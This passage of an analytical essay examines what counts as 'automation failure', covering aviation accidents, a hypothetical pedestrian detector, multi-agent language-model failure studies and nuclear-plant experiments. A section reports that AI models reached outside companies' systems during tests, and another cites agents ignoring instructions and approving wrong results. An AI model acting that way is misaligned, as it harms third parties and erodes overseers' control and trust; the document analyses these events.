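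If the question is only whether the *automation* failed, the most defensible boundary includes everything the automation needs to do its job. If automation does something that a person did or could do, a fair comparison includes everything the person would have to do. A pilot doing MCAS's job would have to judge whether the angle of attack was too high before lowering the nose. The sensor that measures that angle therefore belongs inside the boundary, and the automation failed on both MAX flights. The pilots' training and the FAA's supervision are part of the larger system but fall outside this boundary.

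This boundary is still unclear because functions can share parts. The left sensor on flight 610 supplied data to MCAS, the captain's stick shaker and the corrections to his airspeed and altitude readings. If each of these is a separate piece of automation, one miscalibrated sensor caused several automation failures at once, and the crew had to deal with all of them.

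## Machine learning and AI agents, whose specifications are incomplete

An engineer could test the angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX because someone had written down how accurate it must be. A self-driving car detects people in front of it with a program that nobody wrote out rule by rule. In *machine learning*, engineers give a program many examples and adjust it until it gets most of them right. They use this method because nobody can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a pedestrian. For the same reason, nobody can write a complete specification for the finished part, so engineers often accept it based on its average score in a test.

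### A pedestrian detector that passes its test

A carmaker might buy a pedestrian detector under a contract that requires it to find the pedestrian in at least 99% of 10,000 test images, each containing one.

| Test images | Number | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,500 | 9,481 | 19 | 99.8% |
| Night | 500 | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,901 | 99 | 99.0% |

The detector passes with one image to spare, although it misses about one pedestrian in six at night. With 510 night images instead of 500, it would have scored just under 99% and failed. If the car meets a quarter of its pedestrians at night, the detector will find only about 96% of all the pedestrians it meets. The result is also partly luck, because the detector could easily score anywhere from 98.8% to 99.2% on another 10,000 images of the same kind.

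One night the detector misses a man crossing the road, and the car hits him. The detector has not failed under the contract, which allows it to miss up to 100 pedestrians in the test without specifying which ones. Because this requirement is about an average, no single miss can violate it, whereas a safety valve violates its specification each time it closes too slowly.

The specification is a better candidate. The carmaker sold the car for use at night but tested the detector almost entirely by day, wrongly assuming that the test conditions resembled those on the road (a false K, in the notation of requirements engineering). It could correct this by also requiring 99% at night, and the same detector would then count as a failed component.

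That correction is limited because people out at night differ in ways that affect detection. They may be wearing dark clothes, pushing a bicycle or standing half behind a van. Five such yes-or-no conditions would divide the 500 night images into 32 groups of about 16. A detector that finds 84% of the pedestrians in every group would still find all 16 in a given group about 6% of the time, so roughly two of the 32 groups would look perfect by chance. The carmaker can collect more images for each group, but only once it has thought of the groups.

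Whether the car as a whole failed depends on its other safeguards. A car with this detector could be reasonably safe if it also used radar, or if its self-driving mode were disabled after dark. Taking many images of each person gives the detector more chances to find them, but its misses will tend to occur together, because a man in a dark coat is wearing it in every image. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in five consecutive images would be 0.16⁵, or about 1 in 9,500. The real chance could be far higher.

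If the car is sold for night driving and has no other way of detecting him, the fairest verdict is that the part conformed, the specification was faulty and the system failed. But "conformed" means much less here than it did for the cockpit door. An engineer who knows that the door met its specification knows what it will do when the cabin loses pressure, but can infer very little from a pass about how the detector will respond when a particular person steps into the road.

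Koopman (2024), an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, asks in a set of slides whether safety is just minimising the sum of all risks. He proposes adding *safety constraints*, which are limits that stakeholders place on a risk or another aspect of the system. One of his examples is a self-driving car that blocks a fire engine. Designers can't easily say how much harm that does, and he suggests that rules and regulations can help. For the detector, a constraint might set a maximum miss rate for each listed kind of lighting, so that good results by day could not make up for bad ones at night.

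The contract also sets no limit on false reports. Since every test image contains a pedestrian, a detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would score 100%, and the car would never move. Even rare false reports matter, because a detector that examines ten images a second and wrongly reports a pedestrian once in 100,000 images will do so about every 2.8 hours.

### Cummings on road vehicles

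Cars sometimes brake for things that are not there. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, discusses this "phantom braking" in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In May 2022 the US road safety regulator told Tesla that it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in two Tesla models. Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars seemed to be hit from behind about twice as often as cars with human drivers.

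Complaints do not confirm a defect, and a higher rate of rear-end collisions does not show that phantom braking caused them. But phantom braking and rear-end collisions together would be a good candidate for a dysfunctional interaction. A car may brake needlessly no more often than its maker allows, while the driver behind keeps a distance that would be adequate behind a human driver, who seldom brakes without a reason. Cummings warns regulators that car companies tend to excuse the technology and blame people for misusing it. Here they could blame the driver behind, who may be legally at fault, without learning anything about the braking.

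According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings became a US Navy fighter pilot in the 1980s, as computers were taking over military aircraft, and saw accidents caused by miscommunication between pilots and machines. She also wrote one of the fifteen commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's article. In it, she points out the lack of regulatory requirements for *machine vision*, the software that interprets camera images, and describes a vision system that sensed something and then ruled it out because it did not match its expectations.

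Without these requirements, it can mean little to say that every part of a car met its specification. If no regulator says how well a car must see, the only specification is the manufacturer's own, and the manufacturer can set a target low enough to meet easily. Some freedom is reasonable while the technology is changing quickly, since a regulator that fixed a test too early might get the same sort of misleading average as the imaginary carmaker. But meeting a target that the manufacturer set for itself isn't independent evidence that the car is safe.

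The difficulty in the case of the sensed object is different, because the fault may be a matter of degree. The camera worked if it detected the object, and engineers often want software to discount unlikely readings because sensors produce a lot of noise. But the software may have given its expectations too much weight, and a specification is unlikely to include a limit on that weight.

Cummings proposes looking beyond the individual part. She extends the "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defence line up, with a taxonomy of AI hazards whose layers cover oversight, design, maintenance and testing. This puts some of the responsibility on the computer scientists and engineers who should have foreseen the conditions on the road. In slides on the same theme, *AI Deployment Lessons Learned*, Cummings (2024) says more bluntly that human errors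 in operation "get replaced with human errors in coding".

The slides also rank maintaining AI as highly as creating it. Although software doesn't wear out, the detector's score can drop without any change to the detector, for example if electric scooters become popular and the training images contained none.

Engineers in aviation and chemical plants have long used *hazard analysis* to look for such problems before anyone gets hurt. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that surprisingly little effort has gone into developing formal methods of this kind for whole AI systems, despite growing interest in the harm their elements can cause by interacting.

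### Teams of language-model agents

A *large language model* is a program that learns from a huge amount of text and produces more of it. Its specification is often only a page of instructions in ordinary English, whereas the detector has a numerical target. Developers turn such a model into an *agent* by letting it use tools and take several steps towards a goal. Some combine several agents; for example, one might write a program while another tests it.

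*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in these teams and sorts them into three groups. The researchers collected more than 1,600 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They and expert annotators developed the categories by studying 150 traces closely. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. A language model then applied the categories on a larger scale.

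| Group | Share of labelled failures | Most common kind in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps already completed (15.7%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Approving wrong results (9.1%) |

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often the teams failed or establish that sound agents produced bad results together. Ignoring explicit instructions about the task accounts for 11.8% of the failures, and stepping outside an assigned role for another 1.5%. If an agent's instructions are its specification, these are component failures. Repeating completed steps is harder to classify, since few people would think to forbid it. An agent that fails to ask for clarification (6.8%) may be following an instruction to proceed with the task.

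The largest kind of failure in the coordination group is an agent contradicting itself, which can happen when no other agent is involved, even though this group sounds closest to Leveson's dysfunctional interactions. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are much more clearly failures between agents, and together they make up less than 3% of the total.

Cemri and colleagues have also renamed the first group, which they called "specification issues" in an earlier version of the study. That version, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), had more than 200 traces, and the three shares were about 42%, 37% and 21%. The change matters because a specification issue suggests that somebody gave an agent poor instructions, while a design issue could also be a poor choice of how many agents to use or what they can remember. Neither name fits well when an agent disregards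 clear instructions.

#### What later studies add

Researchers in 2026 have used these categories more often than they have tested them. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies them to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, and finds that approving wrong results best distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. This comparison is useful because a behavior that is equally common in successful runs probably doesn't cause the failures. But the percentages the paper reports for its own runs match those of Cemri and colleagues almost to the decimal. Different agents doing different work are unlikely to produce the same figures, so these percentages shouldn't count as confirmation.

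Other papers show limits in the categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers can't use them to predict which of the 14 failures to expect, even if they know how a team of agents is organised. It also describes a failure that fits no single category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several labels, because several causes can interact. That seems right for this subject, but the study looks only at discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same problems do no harm.

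*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) traces how one agent's error spreads to the others, and finds that scores for the final result don't show this spread. Its experiments used Qwen models, which were not the most capable available. None of these papers repeats the original count with the strongest current models, so it is unknown whether the 2025 shares still hold. Better models may follow instructions more reliably, which would raise the share of failures caused by design and coordination even if those failures became no more frequent.

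There is better evidence that pressure to agree can make a correct minority give way when agents debate a question. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research on this effect. It is sensible to instruct each agent to take the others' views seriously, but doing so can leave the group with a worse answer than one of its members had at the start.

Adding agents also helps less than it may seem to. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if they are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time and costs three times as much as using one agent. The same paper cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed a team at a much lower cost.

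*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with agents in commercial use, including runaway loops and endless retries. A loop could arise even if every agent follows its instructions. For example, one agent might be told to revise a report until a reviewer agent accepts it, and the reviewer told to reject any report that doesn't give a source for every figure. If one figure has no source, both can follow their instructions until the money runs out. A limit on the number of revisions would stop them, but it doesn't obviously belong in either agent's instructions.

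### What "misconfiguration" blames

In 2026, two companies had to decide what to call such an event. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, and Meta on 5 August, that their AI models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. Both spoke of misconfiguration.

Calling a test "misconfigured" attributes the failure to its settings, and so to the people who chose them. This is more candid than blaming a user, since the companies were responsible for their own tests. But someone who hears this description will expect the company to correct the settings, and may not ask whether the model should have stopped by itself.

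Neither disclosure showed that these events were system failures in which every part worked, with the model pursuing its task and the test environment running as someone had set it up. If the company had a written rule that the test must stay cut off from the outside world, a test environment that let the model out did not meet its specification, which is an ordinary component failure. If nobody had written such a rule, the fault was in the specification.

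The model is harder to judge. Its developers may have told it to complete the task and assumed that it could reach nothing real. If so, it arguably conformed to its instruction, in the literal-minded way that Wiener warned about. But they probably also expected it to leave strangers' computers alone, as they would expect of a human tester who noticed that a system belonged to someone else. It is unclear whether that expectation was part of the model's specification, because no document lists everything that a general-purpose model must not do.

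"Misconfiguration" may still be an accurate name for the first thing that went wrong. Using it for the whole event goes too far, because it implies that the model's behaviour was acceptable and only its surroundings were at fault. "Model failure" would imply the opposite. Before choosing either name, an investigator would need to know what the model had been told, what it could have noticed and what the test environment was supposed to prevent.

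## Should these outcomes be called automation failure?

"Misconfiguration" and "model failure" each emphasize one part of an event over the rest. So does "automation failure", a term that human factors researchers have argued about for years. Part of the argument goes back to an experiment in which a valve stuck open in a simulated nuclear power plant. The researchers who ran it thought they had tested how people cope when automation fails, but critics replied that only a valve had failed. The choice of name therefore affected what the results could show.

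### A narrow definition and a broad one

On the narrow definition, automation fails when it stops performing its own function. An autopilot that switches itself off for no reason has failed, but one that flies steadily in the wrong direction because its compass is wrong is still steering as its designers intended, so it has not failed.

Under the broad definition, automation fails whenever it does something its operator did not expect. Skraaning and Jamieson attribute this view to Sebok and Wickens (2017) in their rejoinder to the fifteen commentaries. The opening of the cockpit door on the Alaska Airlines flight would be an automation failure under this definition, because it astonished the crew. It would not be one under the narrow definition, because the latch released when it was supposed to.

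Neither definition fits Chiou's hospital ward well. Each monitor still sounds its alarm, so no function has stopped. The nurses expect false alarms, which is why they ignore them, so another one doesn't surprise them. They did not expect to miss a real emergency, and a defender of the broad definition could count that as a surprise, but it would be a surprise about the ward, not about anything a monitor did.

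Caldwell, who wrote one of the commentaries, finds both definitions logically unsound. Against the broad one, he argues that people learn to use machines by correcting their mistaken ideas about them. A student pilot may not understand how an autopilot works, or may confuse rate of descent with angle of descent, but the autopilot has not failed. An experienced pilot can make a similar mistake by treating a new autopilot like the old one.

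Suppose an autopilot displays "33" for both a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute, depending on its mode. At 140 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means descending only about 820 feet a minute, so a student who wanted that angle but was in rate mode would descend four times too fast. The designer deserves criticism for using the same two digits. But if we say the autopilot failed, we also have to say that the failure disappears once the student learns the difference, even though the aircraft hasn't changed.

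Caldwell objects that the narrow definition separates a task from the features that support it, such as displaying information or recommending a decision. Most automation works alongside people, so he thinks these features are part of it. Only a machine that ran continuously without human input could do without them. This is a good reason to include displays when describing automation, but it doesn't make the narrow definition illogical. An engineer can say that a motor failed without claiming that the motor was the whole machine. A more practical weakness of the narrow definition is that it leaves out many of the events that hurt people.

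### Skraaning and Jamieson's categories

Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a middle course in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, meant to cover what happens in real plants and aircraft while being specific enough for researchers to agree on what they were studying. They classified *mechanisms*, recognisable patterns in how an event unfolds. For example, a sensor feeding false readings to a controller is a mechanism, but the reason the sensor was wrong and the resulting crash are not.

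*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) reproduces the first version, which has four categories. The rejoinder assigns real accidents to each category.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function or gives bad output because of its own hardware, programming, logic or power supply | Midwest Express flight 490: ice on the instruments removed reliable airspeed readings |
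| Systemic automation failure | The automation and the equipment around it work badly together | Air Transat flight 236: an automatic system concealed the failure of a component |
| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people who have to work with it | Asiana flight 214: the automation was in a mode the pilots did not expect |
| Human and organisational slips and misconceptions | People set up, understand or manage the automation badly | Eastern Air Lines flight 401: the crew switched off an automatic function by accident |

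The first three categories come under the heading "automation-induced human performance challenges". Slips and misconceptions stand outside it, which several commentators disliked.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The ice on an instrument in the Midwest Express case sounds like a faulty sensor, and the first version lists faulty sensors under systemic failure if they make the automation behave erratically. The case may count as elementary because the crew only lost a reading. The rejoinder also lists Asiana flight 214 as a systemic failure because the automation worked as intended but outside its *design basis*, the conditions its designers planned for. That seems doubtful, since the aircraft was on an approach and the autothrottle did what Boeing had designed it to do in that mode.

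Loft, another commentator, asked how a systemic failure caused by hidden problems in the logic differs from an interaction breakdown caused by hidden modes. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that designers usually include hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, whereas errors in the logic are accidental. This separates the two categories, but it makes the classification depend on the designers' intent. Two aircraft could behave identically and confuse their pilots in the same way, but belong in different categories because only one manufacturer intended the behavior.

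### What "systemic" includes

"Systemic automation failure" covers considerably more than system failures in which every part works. The table paraphrases its mechanisms from Skraaning's slides, except for a final entry on combinations, and adds whether each one requires a failed part.

| Systemic mechanism | Must a part have failed? |
|---|---|
| Faulty, missing or badly configured sensors or other equipment make the automation behave erratically | Usually |
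| Working automation conceals a component's failure | Yes |
| The automation does not detect a component's failure and carries on towards its usual goals | Yes |
| Automatic systems running side by side undermine each other | No |
| The automation works as intended, but outside its design basis | No |
| Hidden weaknesses in the control logic start a spreading breakdown in special circumstances | It depends on the specification |

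Chiou's ward arguably belongs in the row about systems running side by side, if one monitor's false alarms make nurses ignore another monitor. The Warsaw landing fits the row about the design basis. Both 737 MAX accidents belong in the top row, because a sensor gave false readings. A count of systemic automation failures would therefore be larger than a count of cases in which all the parts conformed, and the two counts are not interchangeable.

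The revised taxonomy draws on the commentators' suggestions. Several commentators pointed out failures of design foresight, in which designers do not anticipate a situation that later arises. Skraaning and Jamieson concede that they should have included these from the beginning. Other suggestions came from accidents that the aviation researcher Randall Mumaw had collected. On Kenya Airways flight 507, for example, an automatic system was never on, which was a reason to widen "inadvertent activation or deactivation" to include forgetting to activate something.

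Aeroflot-Nord flight 821 suggested a more important change, which was to drop the requirement that the automation conceal a failed component. On that flight, the automation compensated for unusual control conditions and so concealed them until it was no longer engaged. If an autopilot quietly holds the wheel to one side against an uneven load, the pilot who switches it off gets the whole load at once. That would qualify under the wider mechanism even if every part of the aircraft were sound.

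Adding such cases brings in extra detail, which can make a taxonomy more accurate but less useful for designing experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson found that the description of each mechanism became more complicated as they tried to cover more variations. Details such as the weather made a mechanism harder to apply to other industries, and naming the social or organisational causes drew attention away from the mechanism itself.

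Van Paassen and colleagues propose a different set of four types of failure. In a *basic* failure, something breaks or loses power. In a *design-induced* failure, the automation runs as programmed but works against what its users, or even its designers, want. In a *coordination* failure, people and automation act on different information or at different speeds. In a *systemic* failure, several automated functions compete for an operator's attention or interfere with each other.

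They put the cockpit door in the design-induced class. According to the rejoinder, that class corresponds fairly well to mechanisms in Skraaning and Jamieson's systemic category. So the door is probably a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy but not in the other, although both have a systemic category. Readers who see an accident called "systemic" need to know which taxonomy the writer was using.

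### The case for the label

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, fully endorses the term "systemic automation failures". She describes it as covering aviation cases in which the automation worked as designed but another, failed part gave it inaccurate data. Her endorsement has limited bearing on Chiou's question, because someone could agree with her about those cases and still hesitate to speak of automation failure when no part has failed.

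Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators judge automation by the support it gives them. This explains why operators call these outcomes "automation failure", but an investigator who has months to work out what happened can be more exact.

The label also makes it harder for a manufacturer to end a conversation by saying that its product worked as designed. Skraaning's slides describe the 737 MAX automation as working "flawlessly" and as its designers intended, but also as failing because it became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. These descriptions are compatible because they are based on different standards. Skraaning and Jamieson object to designers who "cynically" draw the boundary of the automation so narrowly that it doesn't count as having failed.

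They are right to object, but one can also prevent the manufacturer's evasion by saying that the system failed even though the automation followed its design. This takes a few more words than "automation failure", but it is more accurate when every part conformed.

The best remaining argument for the label is practical. Researchers who study automation failure choose their test cases by what they think the phrase means. If they think it means only that a device stops working, they will mostly test that kind of failure. Calling the other cases automation failures includes them among the cases to test. The rejoinder lists as a point of agreement that researchers have studied systemic failures too little.

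### Objections and the replies to them

Chiou worries that reasonable people will take "automation failure" to mean that the failure belongs to the automation. She does like that the phrase presents automation as fallible, which counters the idea that the operator is always the weakest link. But it also leads people to inspect the technology, when the trouble may lie in how an organisation combined several devices or how it treated safety. She worries that the taxonomy's heading, "human performance challenges", could similarly lead people to inspect the operator.

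Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they never meant the taxonomy to help anyone assign blame, and that they have reworded parts of it to prevent misdirected attributions. Chiou had anticipated the first point. A taxonomy's purpose does not control how other people use it. The rewording is a real concession, but it keeps the phrase "automation failure" and changes only the taxonomy's entries, which most people who hear the phrase will never see.

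Mumaw objects to the whole effort to decide what counts as automation failure. He argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* that human factors specialists should concentrate on how an interface shows what the automation is doing. A flight crew should be able to see, among other things, what the automation is set to achieve, whether it is nearing its limits, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene. On this view, the crew of Asiana flight 214 needed to know that nothing was controlling their speed, and it hardly matters whether the accident was an automation failure.

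The rejoinder calls this "unnecessarily self-limiting" and suggests that it would be better to understand recurring mechanisms before deciding how to prevent them. Mumaw's list is useful without any theory of failure, and a designer could start on it immediately. But an interface can display only what some part of the system has detected. If an automatic system is masking a fault that no sensor measures, a designer has to know about that mechanism before the interface can show the fault.

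Endsley objects that the taxonomy mixes causes with effects. It lists accidentally switching off the automation as a human slip, but a badly designed switch can also cause this. A pilot might misunderstand a system because of poor training, which the taxonomy lists as a slip, or because of needlessly complicated automation, which it lists elsewhere. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that a taxonomy sorts things and does not explain them. They say they would have drawn a causal diagram if they had wanted to show causes, and that they distrust simple chains of cause and effect.

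This is a fair defence of taxonomies in general, but it doesn't fully address the complaint, because many entries already contain a cause, such as "due to inadequate training". Once a category includes causes, two people who disagree about why an event happened can classify it differently. Endsley also says that the entries for slips all describe the operator as performing improperly without tracing this to the design or the organisation. The rejoinder is stronger on this point, since most of those entries mention something like poor usability, fatigue or company policy.

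Her most damaging point is that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. She reviewed 26 aviation accidents and incidents and saw no clear difference in their outcomes. But the taxonomy has 13 kinds of failure by her count, an average of two cases each, so her comparison was unlikely to reveal a difference. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the evidence is missing and say they are running experiments to find it.

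One experiment suggests that the kind of failure can matter. Cooke describes a study by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which teams of three took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated drone. Sometimes a display stopped showing location information. At other times a teammate failed, for instance by misunderstanding a request. This teammate was one of the experimenters' helpers, playing an intelligent machine.

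When the display failed, the two real participants worked around it by telling each other what they needed to know. When the supposed machine failed, they kept repeating their request and often moved on without the photograph. Some assumed that they were at fault, reasoning that an intelligent machine ought to know the task better than a beginner. So people may need different help with different failures, although the study did not compare elementary failures with systemic ones.

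Pritchett, who works on air transport safety, thinks the distinctions often don't matter to operators when something goes wrong. Their immediate task is to get back to a stable state, frequently by switching off the automation and doing its work themselves. They can look for the cause later or leave that to the maintenance staff. The Lion Air crew who landed safely the day before the accident did roughly this, cutting the power to the stabiliser without having heard of MCAS.

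The rejoinder treats Pritchett's commentary as a broader inquiry with its own aims, and does not answer this point directly. One answer is that switching off the automation helps only if the automation is causing the trouble. If it has been concealing a leak, the leak will remain. Pritchett is surely right that a crew in difficulty should not be classifying mechanisms. But the people who write the crew's checklists have more time, and they need to know which failures will continue after the automation is switched off.

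A last group of critics, including Cooke and Chiou, find the taxonomy too narrow. Cooke questions why it separates human slips from failures that the automation induces. A driver may overestimate a Tesla partly because its maker calls a feature "Autopilot", in which case the product contributes to the driver's mistake. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they sympathise with treating people and machines as one system, but find this very hard to do in an experiment, even in a realistic simulator. They also ask at what point "automation failure" would cover every unwanted result and stop distinguishing anything.

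### Several definitions at once

Chiou proposes letting several definitions coexist. She notes that she could understand Skraaning and Jamieson whenever they used "automation failure" in the narrow sense, even though they were arguing for a broader one. People do this with many abstract words. She thinks researchers should trust each other to apply a concept faithfully for a particular purpose, and then critically examine how they have done so.

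She would also let one event have several labels. If operators don't know their equipment because of inadequate training, the case could count as both an organisational slip and a breakdown between people and automation. The training might have been inadequate only because nobody had studied the task closely enough to design something simpler. Using both labels would give those responsible for training and those responsible for design a reason to discuss the case with each other. She thinks even an imperfect taxonomy could help testers by giving them a shared store of problems to look for.

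Skraaning and Jamieson agree that no framework is privileged and that other taxonomies can be valid, but they say they have little patience for "language games" about meanings in experimental work. The two positions are closer than their tone suggests, because conversation tolerates looser use of a word than measurement does. A reader can work out from context which sense a writer intends, but someone averaging the results of 20 experiments cannot tell from the numbers which sense each experiment used.

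Suppose in ten experiments an aid goes blank and people take over after 2 seconds, while in ten others it gives plausible but wrong advice and they take 10 seconds. If both are counted as "automation failure", the average is 6 seconds, which describes neither situation. A designer who allowed 6 seconds would give people too little time to respond to wrong advice, the more dangerous of the two. Researchers can use different definitions as long as each study reports which one it used, ideally by describing what the device did.

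### The stuck valve and the lumberjack effect

The *lumberjack effect*, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the claim that more automation helps people in normal conditions but leaves them worse off when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this in 2020 with eight three-person crews of professional operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Each crew worked with its operating procedures automated to four different degrees. In every scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, the automated procedure could not proceed, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to contain the problem. If the lumberjack effect held, more automation should have reduced the operators' *situation awareness*, or grasp of what was going on, and slowed their response. Instead, their awareness scores rose with automation (p = .01, a pattern chance alone would rarely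 produce), and there was no significant effect on response time or task performance. Those two results remained non-significant when data from two more scenarios were added (p = .78 and .70). Critics answered that eight crews were too few, that nobody had validated the awareness questionnaire, that the operators had reported more trouble with higher automation, and that the valve, not the automation, had failed.

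The criticism about the valve depends on the narrow definition. If automation fails only when its own function breaks down, the experiment did not test an automation failure, and its results are little evidence about the lumberjack effect. But operators of real plants have to deal with procedures that cannot continue because a valve is stuck. Endsley, who criticizes the experiment on almost every other ground, accepts the stuck valve as representative of many automation failures. This criticism therefore looks like the weakest of the four.

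That doesn't settle the dispute in Jamieson and Skraaning's favour. Endsley also argues that the crews would have expected another stuck valve after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the crews varied a great deal in when they found the solution, and that some never found it. This makes it unlikely that the task had become trivial, but it doesn't show that the later faults surprised the crews, and surprise is an important part of what makes real failures dangerous.

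The broad name can also lead people to generalise too far. Even a perfect experiment with a stuck valve would not show how crews respond when an automatic system gives them convincing but false information. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, had earlier questioned why design guidance seemed committed to a model of doubtful predictive value. Their question is reasonable, but an experiment on one kind of failure does not test the others, even if that kind is called "automation failure".

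### What researchers have tested

Skraaning and Jamieson suspected that experimenters nearly always simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of function. In one of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez checked this for road vehicles by reviewing 164 studies of automated driving and fitting 93 automation failure events into the taxonomy. Skraaning and Jamieson report in their rejoinder that 82 of the events were interaction breakdowns, in which the automation entered a mode the driver did not expect. They also report that 22 could count as elementary failures and that only two studies used systemic failures.

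Some of the quoted percentages do not match these counts. The 82 breakdowns are given as 88% of the studies, but 82 is 88% of the 93 events and only 50% of the 164 studies. The 22 elementary failures are given as 20%, but they would be 24% of 93 or 13% of 164. The three counts also add up to 106, more than the 93 events. Some studies may have fallen into more than one category, as Chiou would allow, but this alone would not explain the 20%.

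The main finding, that systemic failures were very rare, holds for either total, because two is about 2% of 93 and about 1% of 164. The review also corrects Skraaning and Jamieson's suspicion that experimenters favoured simple loss of function. In these driving studies, unexpected modes were far more common.

Kanaan and Donmez suggest several reasons for the lack of variety. Researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, realistic scenarios are expensive, and some research questions don't need them. Convenience may also play a part, since it is much easier to program a car to hand back control at a set moment than to make two working systems interfere with each other without the participant noticing that the conflict was staged.

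Experiments are also limited by how they usually time failures. Loft says that studies in his field, including his own, typically present participants with a fixed number of failures at random moments. Participants can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, failures depend on circumstances, so experienced people can learn when to be suspicious. This difference matters especially when parts conform to their specifications, because the trouble often arises only in particular conditions. A driver might learn that two systems clash on wet hills, but not if an experiment makes the clashes happen at random.

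Skraaning has been running experiments on systemic failures at the Halden Project, a research programme in Norway on how people operate nuclear plants. He describes operators working alone with a simulator of a small modular reactor. In the example scenarios, the automation may pursue its goals without detecting a failure elsewhere in the plant, mask such a failure, work against another automatic system, or exceed its limitations. The experiments aim to find out how these situations affect people and safety, and then to test ways of helping.

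The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), where Skraaning works, lists the experiments in its meeting programmes. IFE (2023) lists a talk on operator responses to systemic automation failure, and IFE (2024), for a meeting in May 2025, lists one on a second experiment. IFE (2025), a draft programme for October 2026, lists a talk by Skraaning and others, "Making Sense of Automation". The programmes give titles but no findings, so they are evidence that the work has continued, but not that systemic failures are harder to handle.

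When results are available, it will be important to separate the scenarios, because two of the four involve a failure somewhere in the plant and the other two could occur with every part working. Poor average performance across all four would not show whether operators had more trouble when every part worked than when a broken part was hidden.

### Counting failures on the seabed

Records of real operations are less artificial than experiments, but they depend just as much on definitions. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz studied Sentry, a robot that surveys the deep sea for the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. They analysed reports on 445 of the more than 700 dives in the archive. They describe each failure by its cause, the conditions in which it occurred and its effect on the mission, separating what Endsley accuses Skraaning and Jamieson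 of mixing.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
| Mission failed | 24 | 5.4% |

Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a "failure event", which gives a failure rate of 43%. Counting only failed missions would give about 5% for the same dives. The higher figure is useful to an engineer looking for things to fix, but it would badly mislead a scientist who wanted to know the chance of returning without data. Their threshold for failure is also far below Chiou's "drastically unmet", since a dive could count after a small detour.

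The same question of definition arose when two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classified the dive reports. They agreed on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Whenever the models disagreed about whether a dive had failed, GPT-4o had labeled it a failure and Claude had labeled it a success despite some problem. Thierauf and Scheutz thought Claude's inference was more sophisticated, but they still counted these dives as failure events if they included a deviation that someone had corrected.

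Their scheme counts as "software failures" cases in which all the components may be working as expected but do not pass each other critical information. The same subclass includes crashes and memory errors, which are ordinary defects. They found that hardware, software, the environment and human error all contributed substantially and that none caused a majority of the failures. A finer breakdown was beyond the scope of the study, so these records cannot show how often systems failed while every component was working.

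One of their examples is probably such a case. On its 510th dive, Sentry carried a methane sensor on the outside of its frame. The sensor created more drag on one side than the other, and above 0.6 metres a second the robot had difficulty holding its course. It covered all the planned depths, but its path wandered considerably. Nothing in the report suggests that the sensor or the steering had broken, and the operators responded by running the following surveys at 0.6 metres a second or slower.

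## How blame, safety standards and product law treat these outcomes

Sentry's operators slowed the robot down to deal with an unbalanced sensor, and nobody had to answer for the wandering survey. But when a system kills someone, people want to know who is responsible, and the name they give the event may affect where they look. Chiou worries that "automation failure" points people to the technology and "human performance challenges" to the operator, and that neither phrase does much to hold organisations or oversight agencies accountable. Her examples of what the phrases miss are medical devices that work badly together, the known limits of people who monitor machines, and poor *safety culture*, meaning an organisation's shared attitudes and habits in dealing with risk.

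Skraaning and Jamieson reply that they attribute all such lapses by operators to external factors, but they also support a "just culture", which does not tolerate reckless behaviour. This exception matters because people often disagree after a fatal accident about whether the operator was reckless or had a job that almost anyone would do badly.

They disagreed about this after a pedestrian died in Arizona in 2018. The case is a good test of Chiou's claim because investigators looked at the software, the operator, the company and the regulators.

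### The death in Tempe

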